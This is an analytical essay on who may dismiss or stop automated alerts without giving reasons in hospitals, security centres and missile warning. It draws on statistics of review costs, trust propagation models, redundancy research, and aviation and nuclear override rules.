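# Whose Override Is Accepted: Trust in Individual Judgment in Organizations That Oversee Automated Systems

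## What it means to accept an override without asking why

Automated systems that monitor patients' hearts, computer networks and the sky raise far more warnings than people can investigate. The organizations that run these systems depend on their staff to dismiss most of the warnings. Some staff can dismiss a warning without being questioned, while others have to explain their decision first.

In a hypothetical hospital ward, a heart monitor sounds at two in the morning. A senior nurse looks at the patient, says a lead has come loose, and silences the alarm. The doctor on call nods and goes back to her notes. The next night the same patient's monitor sounds again, and a nurse in his second month silences it for the same reason. This time the doctor asks how he knows it is the lead and whether he took a pulse, and he spends four minutes showing her that he is also right.

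The alarm was the same on both nights, so the doctor was responding to the nurse. Whether that was wise depends on how often each nurse is right, which the doctor may not know.

An *alert* is a signal from an automated system that something may need action; an audible or urgent alert is called an alarm. An *override* is a person's decision to set aside what the system signals, recommends or is doing. It can be a *dismissal*, which treats an alert as false or unimportant and needing no further action, or a *stop*, which halts an action the system is taking or recommends. *Standing* is the degree to which an organization accepts a person's overrides without asking for reasons. The senior nurse has more standing than her colleague, but she might lose it if she moved to another hospital, and it might cover loose leads but not ventilators. The doctor acts here as a *review layer*, which is a person,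 team or model that checks the decision of the layer below before it becomes final. *Escalation* means passing an alert or a decision up to the next review layer.

### Three policies on reasons

"Nobody asked her why" can mean that an organization never asks for reasons, or that it lets the override take effect at once and asks afterwards, at the end of the shift or in a weekly review. An organization may instead hold the override back until somebody has heard and accepted the reasons. An *unexplained override* is one that takes effect without the person having to give reasons first, so the term covers both never asking and asking afterwards. People probably confuse these two because they look the same at the moment of decision.

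An organization can ask a person to explain an override beforehand, afterwards, or not at all. Asking afterwards gives it a record of what the person saw and thought, which it can compare with what happened. If it never asks, it has at most a record of the outcome. Only requiring reasons beforehand can directly block a bad override, but this takes time when time may be shortest. It also gives the reviewer a veto, so the decision depends on the reviewer's judgment as well.

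A good argument against making people justify themselves in an emergency is not an argument for never asking them. A policy that appears to require reasons first may also not do so in practice. If software will not close an alert until the user fills in a reason box, but the box accepts any text, the override goes through whatever the user types. In practice, the organization is asking for reasons afterwards, or not asking at all if nobody reads the entries.

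### Dismissals and stops

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act treats overriding an output and halting a system as separate powers. One clause covers the human overseer's ability to "disregard, override or reverse" the output of a high-risk system. Another covers the ability to interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".

A mistaken stop usually does little harm because it leaves the system in a safe state. Work is delayed while someone investigates, then resumes. The mistake is also hard to overlook, since a halted system tends to annoy the people waiting for it. A mistaken dismissal of an alert is much harder to notice. The alert drops out of the queue, the people higher up may never learn that it existed, and the first sign of the error can be the disaster that the alert was about. It would therefore be consistent for an organization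 to let anyone stop a system without giving a reason and still expect reasons for certain dismissals.

This rule of thumb has exceptions. Some systems, such as a ventilator or an interceptor on its way to a real incoming missile, have no safe state to halt in. In missile warning, believing a false alert could be as terrible as dismissing a true one, because leaders might retaliate against an attack that never took place.

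Dismissals also vary in how much they cover. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of the rules that security tools use to detect intrusions, distinguishes triaging the alerts a rule produces from narrowing the rule itself, which is permanent. An analyst who closes one alert dismisses only that alert, which she can examine. If she writes an exception into the rule, she dismisses every later alert of that kind before anyone has seen it. She may have enough standing to close a single alert but far too little to rewrite the rule.

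### Who sees the alert first

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from three workplaces.

In US missile warning, the crews of space warning squadrons see an alert first, as they watch data from infrared satellites and ground radars. The directive that sets out their duties, Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), has them report to the Missile Warning Centers and to the command center of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace defence command. These centers inform the president, the secretary of defense and the Canadian prime minister, among others. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) describes timelines shrinking from minutes to seconds once the first alert arrives. *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* (Shafran, 2026) reports that the center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado processed more than 7,700 missile events under a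 single commander.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, describe nurses as the main recipients of hospital alarms and the main responders to them, with nurse managers shaping how each unit handles them. Doctors have authority over nurses on treatment. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, any intervention after an alarm is made by a physician, in consultation with one or on a physician's orders, according to Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*.

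A security operations centre is the team that watches an organization's computers for intruders. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which Tier 1 analysts sort incoming alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for threats and do forensic work. Tier 1 analysts are typically the most junior staff, and they escalate only the alerts they think may be threats, so most of the alerts they dismiss go no further.

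### A thousand alerts

The same arithmetic applies in all three workplaces. Suppose a detector screens 100,000 events, of which 10 are real trouble. It catches all 10, but it also wrongly flags 990 of the 99,990 harmless events, or just under 1%. The staff receive 1,000 alerts, and 99% of them are false, even though the detector missed nothing and correctly cleared 99% of the harmless events.

The cause is the base rate, meaning how common real trouble is among everything the detector examines. Here harmless events outnumber real ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a detector that catches every real event and has a small error rate on harmless ones will produce far more false alerts than true ones. Ordinary improvement does not help much. For even half of the alerts to be real, the detector would have to cut its false alerts from 990 to 10 without losing any true ones. Axelsson (1999) made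 this argument for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detection system.

In real queues, the share of alerts that need action can be lower or higher than in the invented example. The security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications gave researchers four years of its network alerts, about 115 million of them. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and could tie only 0.01% of them to successful attacks. That is one in 10,000, a hundredth of the share in the example. The team had nine members, so even a quiet day brought more than 2,600 alerts for each of them, although from 2020 an automatic router reduced the load by blocking suspicious addresses.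 In intensive care, the share is much higher than in the example. Klopfenstein and colleagues put the share of alarms that call for an intervention at under 23%, and Liu and colleagues cite studies in which more than 80% call for none. But there are many patients, and their monitors are sensitive. The same paper gives a figure of roughly 820 alarms per patient per day.

Many of the alerts called "false" in these queues are accurate. Of the alerts that Yang and colleagues examined, 49% were what security analysts call benign triggers, in which the detector correctly matched its rule but the activity had a legitimate business explanation. At least another 27% came from attacks that failed. Similarly, a hospital monitor may accurately measure a low oxygen level in a patient who needs nothing done about it. Dismissing such alerts takes knowledge of the patient or the organization, which a better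 sensor would not supply. That is a large part of why people are given the job, and why it matters which people. When 990 of every 1,000 alerts lead nowhere, no organization can demand a full justification for each dismissal, so it has to place some trust in someone's judgment.

People who work such a queue can develop *alarm fatigue*, a decline in attention to alerts after exposure to many false or trivial ones. Paying less attention is partly sensible when 990 of 1,000 alerts don't matter, but it does harm when the 10 real ones get less attention too. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 articles on the subject in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*. In one of the studies they cover, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. This figure is based on nurses' own reports, and until recently researchers had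 no validated way to measure alarm fatigue. Klopfenstein and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether cutting the number of needless alarms reduces the fatigue.

*Automation bias* is the opposite tendency, to follow an automated system, or its silence, despite available evidence that the system is wrong. The detector in the example caught all 10 real events, so people who work with it learn to trust its silence, even though they doubt its alerts. If it misses an eleventh event, they may not be looking. Real detectors do miss events. Of the 11 successful attacks at the Illinois centre during the four years, four were undetectable from the network alerts.

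*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows how strongly people can be drawn to rely on an automated aid. In it, 80 students worked through simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events, but it stayed silent on six occasions. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, so taking it away would have removed the bias but made performance worse.

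In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people do not look at contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they see the evidence and follow the system anyway. They regard the weak form as something like negligence and the strong form as misplaced deference. They think errors made under an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept. That seems right, and it matters for blame, since a clerk with three seconds per case is in no position to defer or to refuse. Overriding a machine is not in itself a sign of good judgment either, because people who have seen a system fail may reject its advice even where it outperforms them, an error the paper discusses as *algorithm aversion*.

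An organization's rules can bias its staff towards an automated system or towards human judgment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS and finds a bias towards the system in the Army's practice and towards the human in the Navy's. Rules about when staff must give reasons can also create a bias. If people must explain themselves whenever they disagree with the machine, but never when they agree, then agreeing is less work, and tired people will do it more often.

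### What standing may rest on

The doctor in the opening scene might have believed the senior nurse for several reasons. The nurse might outrank her colleague, hold a specialist qualification in intensive care, or have twenty years of experience. The doctor might know her *track record*, meaning how her earlier dismissals turned out. The two might have worked many nights together and got on. Or it might have been enough that the nurse, unlike the doctor, was at the bedside and could see the lead.

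Some of these grounds appear in general accounts of authority. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer writing for the Modern War Institute, lists five sources of authority in organizations: position, expertise, personal relationships, the power to coerce and the power to reward. Coercion and reward make a person's standing harder to judge because they can produce acceptance that looks just like trust. For example, a junior doctor may let a senior colleague's override pass because questioning it would be unpleasant.

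The list leaves out being closest to the facts, and the person who is closest may not be the most senior. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Cheyenne Mountain Systems Center*, a lieutenant generally commands the crew that looks after the missile warning network, a lower rank than was usual before the Space Force took over. One member of the unit says operators can decide on changes to the network "all on their own" because they know the system so well. Those decisions are about keeping a network running, though, and letting the same lieutenant declare a missile alert false would be a further step.

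People who do this work seem to mention experience most readily as a reason to accept an override. Nurses told Liu and colleagues that experience helps them see which alarms matter, and that junior staff often do not know how to respond. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had failed to flag. Long practice with a reliable system may make people better at recognizing its false alerts, but also more likely to assume that nothing is wrong when it gives no alert.

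A track record is hard to use as grounds for accepting an override, even though it sounds like the most defensible one. Only 10 of the 1,000 alerts are real, so someone who dismisses every alert without looking is right 99% of the time and still has about a 60% chance of a spotless record after 50 alerts. A colleague who examines every alert carefully and escalates the 10 real ones along with 5 false ones is right 99.5% of the time. The more useful comparison is how many of the 10 real alerts each person caught, which an organization can know only if it finds out what happened to the alerts its people dismissed. Rank, credentials and years of service are much easier to see. Whether they go along with being right about alerts is a factual question that override records, fieldwork and experiments can each partly answer.

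## How much trust an override needs, and how trust passes along a chain

A doctor who questions a nurse about a silenced alarm uses time she could have given to another patient. She should ask only when the harm she can expect to prevent outweighs the lost time, and otherwise accept the nurse's decision. Whether to ask depends on how good the nurse is, and also on several factors unrelated to the nurse.

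### The price of a second look

Let p be the chance that a dismissed alert was real, and L the loss if nobody acts on a real one. Let c be the cost of reviewing a dismissal, and d the share of wrong dismissals that a review would catch, since reviewers overlook things too. A review saves L only if the alert was real and the reviewer notices, so on average it saves p × d × L. An organization should therefore accept a dismissal without review when

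p × d × L < c

or, which comes to the same thing, when L is less than c / (p × d). Written the second way, the rule puts a ceiling in dollars on the dismissals that a given person can make unreviewed.

Two hypothetical analysts each review the 1,000 alerts from the earlier example, of which 10 are real. Both dismiss 940 of the 990 false alerts and escalate the other 50. Analyst A also dismisses 1 of the 10 real alerts, and analyst B dismisses 4. Their overall accuracy is almost the same, since A classifies 949 alerts correctly and B 946. But one in 941 of A's dismissals is a mistake, compared with one in 236 of B's. If reviewing a dismissal costs $10 and catches 80% of mistakes, A's dismissals should be accepted without review when the potential loss from a missed alert is up to about $11,760, and B's only when it is up to $2,950.

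The total costs lead to the same conclusion. Reviewing all of A's dismissals would cost $9,410 and prevent 0.8 misses on average, or about $11,760 per miss prevented. Reviewing all of B's would cost $9,440 and prevent 3.2, or about $2,950 per miss prevented. If a missed intrusion on an ordinary laptop costs $2,000, neither analyst should have to explain a dismissal there. If it costs $8,000, only B should. On a payroll server where a miss costs $50,000, someone should check both analysts' dismissals, and checking A's is no criticism of A.

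The ceiling can also change while the analyst's habits stay the same. Suppose the only available reviewer catches 20% of mistakes instead of 80%. B's ceiling rises to $11,800, slightly above A's earlier ceiling, although B is as careless as before. An organization can be right to leave someone's overrides alone because it has nobody better to check them, and from outside this looks just like trust. B's ceiling also rises, to almost $297,000, if B moves to a queue where only one alert in 10,000 is real, because nearly every alert there is harmless and so nearly all of B's dismissals are correct. Trust earned on a queue with few real alerts may therefore be a poor guide to what a person would do on a queue with many.

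For a stop, p is the chance that it was mistaken, and L is the loss from a mistaken stop, which is usually small when the system halts safely.

The rule gives every dismissal by the same person the same p, although the senior nurse is surely more reliable about a loose lead she can see than about a strange rhythm. If the organization could tell which dismissals were doubtful, it would do better to review only those. The cost c has to include the harm that reviews do, such as delay and the occasional correct dismissal that a reviewer reverses. Because the rule relies on averages, it suits laptops better than missile warning. Nobody can put a sensible figure on dismissing a real attack, and a rule that always requires review is not much use to a crew with seconds to decide. The rule also treats people's behaviour as fixed, but someone who knows that a colleague will check may work harder or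 less hard.

### Three hundred real alerts

To apply the rule, an organization needs to know how often a person misses real alerts. If someone's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n real alerts in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. A clean run is weak evidence if a fairly careless person could also have produced it by luck. An organization willing to be fooled 5% of the time can rule out only the miss rates that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 for m gives a cutoff of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

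So 30 real alerts without a miss show only that the miss rate is probably below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 real alerts. If one alert in a hundred is real, that means 30,000 alerts in all, and an analyst who handles 100 a shift would need 300 shifts without a miss. It can take far longer in the workplaces described earlier. The network alerts at the Illinois supercomputing centre could have revealed seven successful attacks in four years. At that rate, 300 attacks would take about 170 years, even if one person handled them all.

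Ten real alerts are also too few to tell a good analyst from a poor one, though that should be easier than proving that somebody is excellent. The fourfold difference between A's and B's ceilings could be due to chance. If they were equally able and had missed five real alerts between them, chance would divide the misses at least as unevenly as one against four about 30% of the time. A's single miss in 10 is also compatible with a true miss rate as high as 39%, which is about what B's seems to be.

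All this assumes that somebody learns how each dismissed alert turned out. An organization could review a random 5% of A's dismissals, but with a reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes, it could expect to find only one mistake per 25,000 alerts or so. Planting test alerts with known answers is quicker, but it only measures how people handle test alerts, which they may learn to recognize. The organization also changes its detectors and its staff change jobs, so part of any long record is out of date.

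Organizations therefore fall back on rank and reputation, which has a reasonable statistical basis. Thirty senior analysts with 10 real alerts each supply the 300 that none of them could supply alone, so an organization can learn how well senior analysts do as a group long before it knows much about any individual. But if A and B are both senior, they get the same standing. Rank is also only a guess about skill unless the organization compares the real alerts that senior people miss with those that junior people miss, which it may never do.

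Reputation is also a biased measure of judgment, because mistaken dismissals are so hard to notice. A reviewer who escalates 50 false alerts annoys the people who have to investigate them, but those people may never learn that another reviewer dismissed four real ones. In the worst case, a reviewer could earn a reputation for good judgment just by rarely bothering anyone.

### Why a busy superior says yes

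A superior who has doubts about a subordinate may still approve nearly everything he proposes. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how this happens. It distinguishes *formal authority*, a position's right under the rules to make a decision, from *real authority*, effective control over that decision. Real authority often belongs to whoever has the information.

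In their model a subordinate looks into a set of possible projects. With probability e he learns what each is worth, and otherwise he learns nothing. The superior may investigate too, and she succeeds with probability E. Both pay for a better chance of learning with effort. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only he is informed, he proposes the project he likes best, which on average is worth a fraction α of B to her. (Aghion and Tirole call α congruence; it measures how closely his interests match hers.) At least one of the projects would be a disaster for her and she cannot tell which, so choosing for herself would be reckless. She approves his proposal. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

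E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

The subordinate gets his way whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e. If he is informed 80% of the time and she is informed half of the time, he has real authority over 40% of decisions. If she then has to supervise more people and can inform herself only 10% of the time, his share rises to 72%, even though the rules are the same and she can still overrule him. Aghion and Tirole say that an overloaded superior "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects", and a doctor covering four wards at night is presumably in a similar position.

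Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in this as well as a harm. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to find things out, so he works harder when she interferes less. In the example, if α is 0.9, she starts with an expected 0.86 of B. If her attention drops to 10% and he carries on as before, she gets 0.75. But if her absence prompts him to become informed 95% of the time, she gets 0.87, slightly more than at the start, and saves herself the effort. They conclude that the best-run firm in their model always overloads its superiors somewhat, because a subordinate will believe a busy superior's promise not to interfere, but would not believe one who merely announced that she would be out playing golf.

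Urgency has a similar effect. When a proposal loses value with every day of delay, the superior investigates only briefly, or approves it without investigating if she thinks the subordinate's interests are close enough to her own. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from forbearance, though the two look the same to an observer who sees only that she agreed. In forbearance, a superior who knows better lets small matters go so that her subordinates learn that she steps in only on important ones.

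They also consider letting the subordinate act at once while the superior keeps the right to reverse him later. Because reversal is costly, she uses it only when the damage is large. This arrangement resembles asking for reasons afterwards, and in their model it falls between full control and full delegation in both the initiative it encourages and the control it gives up. For dismissals, it works only if the decision can still be reversed. A reviewer can reopen a closed security alert the next morning, but a patient whose alarm was wrongly silenced may die before then.

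Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that the superior's helplessness follows partly from how they set up the payoffs. If she would rather have no project than a bad one, and the subordinate has evidence she could verify at no cost, she can refuse to approve his proposal until he shows that it is not one of the bad ones, even if she has no information of her own. This suggests that reasons are worth asking for when they can be checked easily. A nurse who says that a lead has come loose can point to the lead. If she says instead that a patient "just looks all right," she has no such evidence to show, and questioning her will mostly reveal how confident she sounds.

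Two of the model's assumptions fit alert work badly. The first is that the subordinate either knows everything or knows that he knows nothing and admits it. He may propose what suits him, but he never makes an honest mistake, and honest mistakes are most of what a reviewer of dismissals is looking for. The second is that more supervision always discourages him. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with models of monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as bad behaviour, such as embezzlement, and closer checking improves conduct. Alert work has elements of both. Checks should reduce recognizably bad behaviour, such as closing a ticket without opening it. But following up an odd pattern that nobody asked about takes initiative, which constant second-guessing might discourage. So the favourable result about overload probably holds more for an analyst who hunts for new threats than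 for one who clears a queue.

### Trusting someone's judgment of other people

Rubber-stamping can occur at every level of an organization. Suppose an analyst tells a shift lead that none of the night's alerts was a real threat. The shift lead tells a manager, who tells the security director. Each accepts the report, but only the shift lead is trusting someone to judge alerts.

Computer scientists who study trust distinguish *functional trust*, which is trust in someone to do a task well, from *referral trust*, which is trust in someone to judge correctly how reliable another person or system is. *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang and Bhuiyan, 2008) gives the example of Alice, who asks Bob to recommend a car mechanic and is told to try David. Bob has functional trust in David to do the repairs, while Alice has referral trust in Bob, who may not be able to repair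 a car himself. In the security team, the shift lead has functional trust in the analyst, the manager has referral trust in the shift lead, and the director has referral trust in the manager. A good analyst promoted to shift lead has a record of judging alerts, but the new job consists largely of judging people, so the record may not carry over.

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, is a method for calculating with such trust. It describes an opinion by its belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. After r good experiences and s bad ones, belief is r / (r + s + 2), disbelief is s / (r + s + 2), and uncertainty is the remainder. Analyst A, who caught 9 real alerts and missed 1, gets a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.17. A fourth number is the trust one would place in a person one knew nothing about. Multiplying this number by the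 uncertainty and adding the belief gives a single estimate of trust.

An organization could legitimately use rank to set a starting figure, such as 0.9 for senior people and 0.5 for newcomers. Before any record exists, the starting figure is the whole estimate. After 10 real alerts it has a weight of 17%, so a newcomer who caught 9 of them comes out at 0.83 and a senior colleague who caught 6 at 0.65. After 300 alerts it has almost no effect. The formula here gives the starting figure the same weight as two observations. An organization with good evidence about its senior staff could reasonably give it more, but letting rank count for as much after ten years as on the first day is much harder to defend.

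Jøsang passes trust along a chain by multiplying, an operation called *discounting*. If Alice's belief in Bob as a judge of mechanics is 0.9 and Bob's belief in David is 0.9, her belief in David is 0.81. Three links of 0.9, like those from the director to the analyst, give 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The remaining 0.27 is uncertainty, not disbelief. The director has no evidence that the analyst is bad, but has less reason than the shift lead to think the analyst is good. This would justify checking a sample of the analyst's work but not rejecting the analyst's word. For the same reason, if Alice thinks Bob is a hopeless judge of mechanics, his praise of David leaves her with no opinion of David rather than a low one.

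Researchers still use the method. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) sets out the discounting formula in its account of subjective logic, and *PaTAS* (2025) applies it to trust in neural networks. But Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, object that the formula makes little sense for handling evidence. Under it, Alice can never end up with more evidence about David than she has about Bob, however much Bob knows about David. Suppose Alice has had 18 good experiences with Bob, which gives a belief of 0.9. If Bob has also had 18 good experiences with David, the formula leaves Alice with the equivalent of 8.5 good experiences with David. If Bob has had 1,800, it leaves her with the equivalent of 17.8.

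Škorić and colleagues would instead scale Bob's evidence by Alice's trust in him, so with a weight of 0.9, his 1,800 experiences would count as 1,620. The better approach seems to depend on why Bob might be unreliable. If he is a little careless, only some of his observations are bad, and scaling is right. If he might be inventing all of them, 1,800 experiences are worth no more than 18, and the cap is sensible. A director who worries that shift leads are careless should therefore use a different formula from one who worries that they are lying.

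Endorsements that share a source are a problem under either approach. When two people vouch for someone independently, subjective logic adds up their evidence. Two separate two-link chains that each give a belief of 0.81 alone give 0.895 together. But if two managers praise an analyst to the director, and both got their opinion from the same shift lead, the director has counted one body of evidence twice. Good reputations in small professions probably benefit from this kind of double counting. To prevent it, Jøsang and Bhuiyan require the user to remove overlapping paths, or split the shared evidence between them, before calculating. That takes a record of who heard what from whom, which few organizations have.

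Jøsang later came to doubt this kind of calculation. In *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning*, Jøsang, Ažderska and Marsh (2012) call every mathematical operator for passing trust along a chain "ad hoc" and expect any simple one to predict human behaviour poorly. However, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, could describe people's trust in drones better by including what a trusted teammate reported. The figure of 0.73 is best read as a sign that confidence should fall as a judgment passes through more people, rather than as a measure of how much. If a director is as sure as the shift lead, some doubt was lost as the judgment was passed along.

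### Why trust may not pass along at all

All of these formulas assume that trust passes along a chain, though in weakened form. Christianson and Harbison (1997) argue in *Why isn't trust transitive?* that no one has to accept this assumption. (A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. This is true of "taller than" but not of "is a friend of".) Their main worry is that if trust passed along automatically, Bob could add people to the list of those Alice trusts without her consent, and perhaps without her knowledge.

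Christianson (2013) later illustrated the argument in *Living in an Impossible World* with an example about a garage. Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob honestly recommends Carol because she has always done excellent work for him. But her work for Bob is excellent because she would like to go out with him, and Alice gets worse service. Bob is right to trust Carol with his own car, but his evidence is only about how she treats him. Similarly, a senior doctor may sincerely vouch for a nurse who is always careful when that doctor is on the ward but might not be at other times.

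Christianson separates trust from reliance, which does pass along a chain. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. Trust, as he uses the word, also means being open to harm that one cannot rule out, and Alice may be able to rule it out. In another of his examples, Bob issues a security certificate based on tests that Carol carried out. The tests are public, so Alice can repeat them if she has the skill, without needing to trust Carol or even know that Carol exists. This is a good reason to give people higher up access to the raw evidence behind an alert, since a director who can open the original alert still relies on the analyst but has less need to trust the analyst.

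Christianson and Jøsang disagree less than they seem to. Jøsang and Bhuiyan say that Alice can derive trust in David only if she knows that Bob trusts him, for instance because Bob has recommended him to her. Christianson objects to trust that spreads without her knowledge, which seems to be the more likely case in organizations. A director who decided two years ago to accept what the night shift clears may not hear that the experienced lead has left, or that the shift now closes one kind of alert with an automatic rule. The director's decision still stands, but it now applies to people and software the director has never considered.

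### When the second reviewer is not a second reviewer

Organizations add layers of review because they expect each layer to catch what the one below missed. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of real alerts, and an alert is lost only if both dismiss it. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 10% of the 10% the first missed, so together they miss 1%.

Now suppose that the second reviewer accepts 80% of the first reviewer's clearances without checking them and examines only the remaining 20%. Of every 100 real alerts, the first reviewer wrongly clears 10. The second passes 8 of these unseen, examines the other 2, and misses 10% of those, or 0.2. Together they miss 8.2%. It would take 12 reviewers like the second, added after the first, to bring the misses below the 1% that one independent second reviewer would achieve.

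If the second reviewer checks a random 20% of items and approves the rest without spending time on them, the organization gets a fifth of the protection for a fifth of the time, which can be worthwhile under the acceptance rule. The danger is that the organization believes its miss rate is 1% when it is actually 8.2%, and uses the wrong figure to decide how careful the first reviewer needs to be.

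Even if two reviewers both look at every alert, their errors may not be independent. If they use the same dashboard and it omits the one field that would reveal an intruder, both will miss the intruder however carefully they look. The 1% figure is right only if the second reviewer is as accurate on the alerts the first got wrong as on any others. Those alerts are likely to be the hardest in the queue, so even two diligent reviewers with different dashboards would probably miss more than 1%.

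Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made a related argument about guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities, and Sagan gave three reasons why this could reduce security. A single fault can defeat all the guards at once, which engineers call a common-mode error. Each guard may make less effort because the others are there, which he calls social shirking. People who feel better protected may take more risks, which he calls overcompensation. The shared dashboard is a source of common-mode error, and the second reviewer's 80% is social shirking if the first reviewer's approval causes it. An organization overcompensates if it hires less experienced first reviewers because it has a second layer.

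Sagan's argument shows how extra protection could backfire, but not that it usually does. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can show only that a mechanism would work as described if people behaved as the programmer assumed, so how much real reviewers rely on each other still has to be measured.

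It also matters what the second layer gets to see. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, study how an organization's structure combines two kinds of mistake that people make, rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any unit can approve it alone. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

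For alerts, the "project" is a dismissal. Take two reviewers who are both as good as analyst A and whose mistakes are independent, and give them the 1,000 alerts:

| Arrangement | Real alerts missed, of 10 | False alerts still open, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1 | 50 |
| A dismissal stands only if both agree | 0.1 | 97 |
| Either reviewer can dismiss alone | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The same two people miss nearly 20 times as many real alerts under one arrangement as under the other. Neither arrangement is better in general, because the one that misses fewer real alerts leaves almost twice as many false alerts to investigate as a single reviewer would. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the gains from more evaluation against its cost.

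The usual security operations centre has the last of these arrangements, although its organization chart looks like a hierarchy. Any tier can dismiss an alert alone, so each added tier is another chance to miss a real attack. If three tiers each wrongly dismiss 10% of the real alerts they see, the centre acts on about 73% of real alerts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and misses the other 27%. A manager who responds to a missed intrusion by adding a tier of senior experts will get fewer false alarms, but also slightly more missed intrusions unless the experts review the alerts Tier 1 dismissed.

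Sah and Stiglitz's comparison, in this simple form, treats the reviewers' mistakes as independent. Deference changes the result here too, but in the opposite direction. If Tier 2 accepts 80% of what Tier 1 escalates without examining it, two tiers miss 11.8% of real alerts instead of 19%, because Tier 2 has fewer chances to dismiss a real one. However, about 40 false alerts are left open instead of 2 or 3. Trusting a subordinate's alarms therefore reduces misses, while trusting their all-clears increases them, so an organization that wants to catch more real attacks should be more sceptical of all-clears than of alarms.

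## Written rules on who may override and who must explain

The argument so far implies that an organization should let almost anyone raise an alarm or stop a system. It should question only people who dismiss alerts, and ask them fewer questions as evidence of their skill builds up. Written rules in aviation, nuclear power, the US military, hospitals and European law come fairly close to this on who may stop a system. But they almost never base a person's right to override on how that person's earlier overrides turned out.

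Written rules show what an organization intends, but they are poor evidence of what its staff do in practice. They are easiest to compare on four points: who has the right to override, what that right covers (dismissals, stops or something else), whether and when the person must give reasons, and who can reverse the decision. The aviation and nuclear rules are only analogies, because they are mostly about setting aside regulations rather than a machine's alerts. But they also deal with what to do when someone on the spot thinks a standing instruction is wrong and there is little time to discuss it.

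### Pilots and reactor operators

The US rule *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, she may deviate from any rule in the same part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires. Afterwards she must send a written report to the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, but only if asked.

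This is an almost completely unexplained override. The pilot gives her reasons afterwards or not at all, and the rule names nobody who can reverse her decision during the flight. One justification is probably that she is on board. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, her interests are about as congruent with the passengers' as anyone's could be, so the agency needs to worry about her mistakes but hardly about her motives.

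A neighbouring rule deals directly with an automated system called TCAS, which tells a pilot to climb or descend when two aircraft come too close. Under this clearance rule in the eCFR, a pilot may leave the path that an air traffic controller has cleared in order to follow TCAS, and must notify the controllers as soon as possible. Before the government added this permission (Federal Register, 1995), the wording suggested that only an emergency could justify leaving a clearance, although officials had been telling pilots otherwise since the system's first trials. For years, then, anyone who relied on the written rule would have been wrong about what pilots could do. The permission covers only a pilot who follows TCAS against a human controller, so a pilot who distrusts TCAS has to rely on her general authority.

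Nuclear plants have a similar emergency power with an extra check. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x) (eCFR), a plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence or its technical specifications (its operating limits) when the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission confirms that the plant does not need the regulator's prior approval, but a related section requires the plant to report the departure within an hour.

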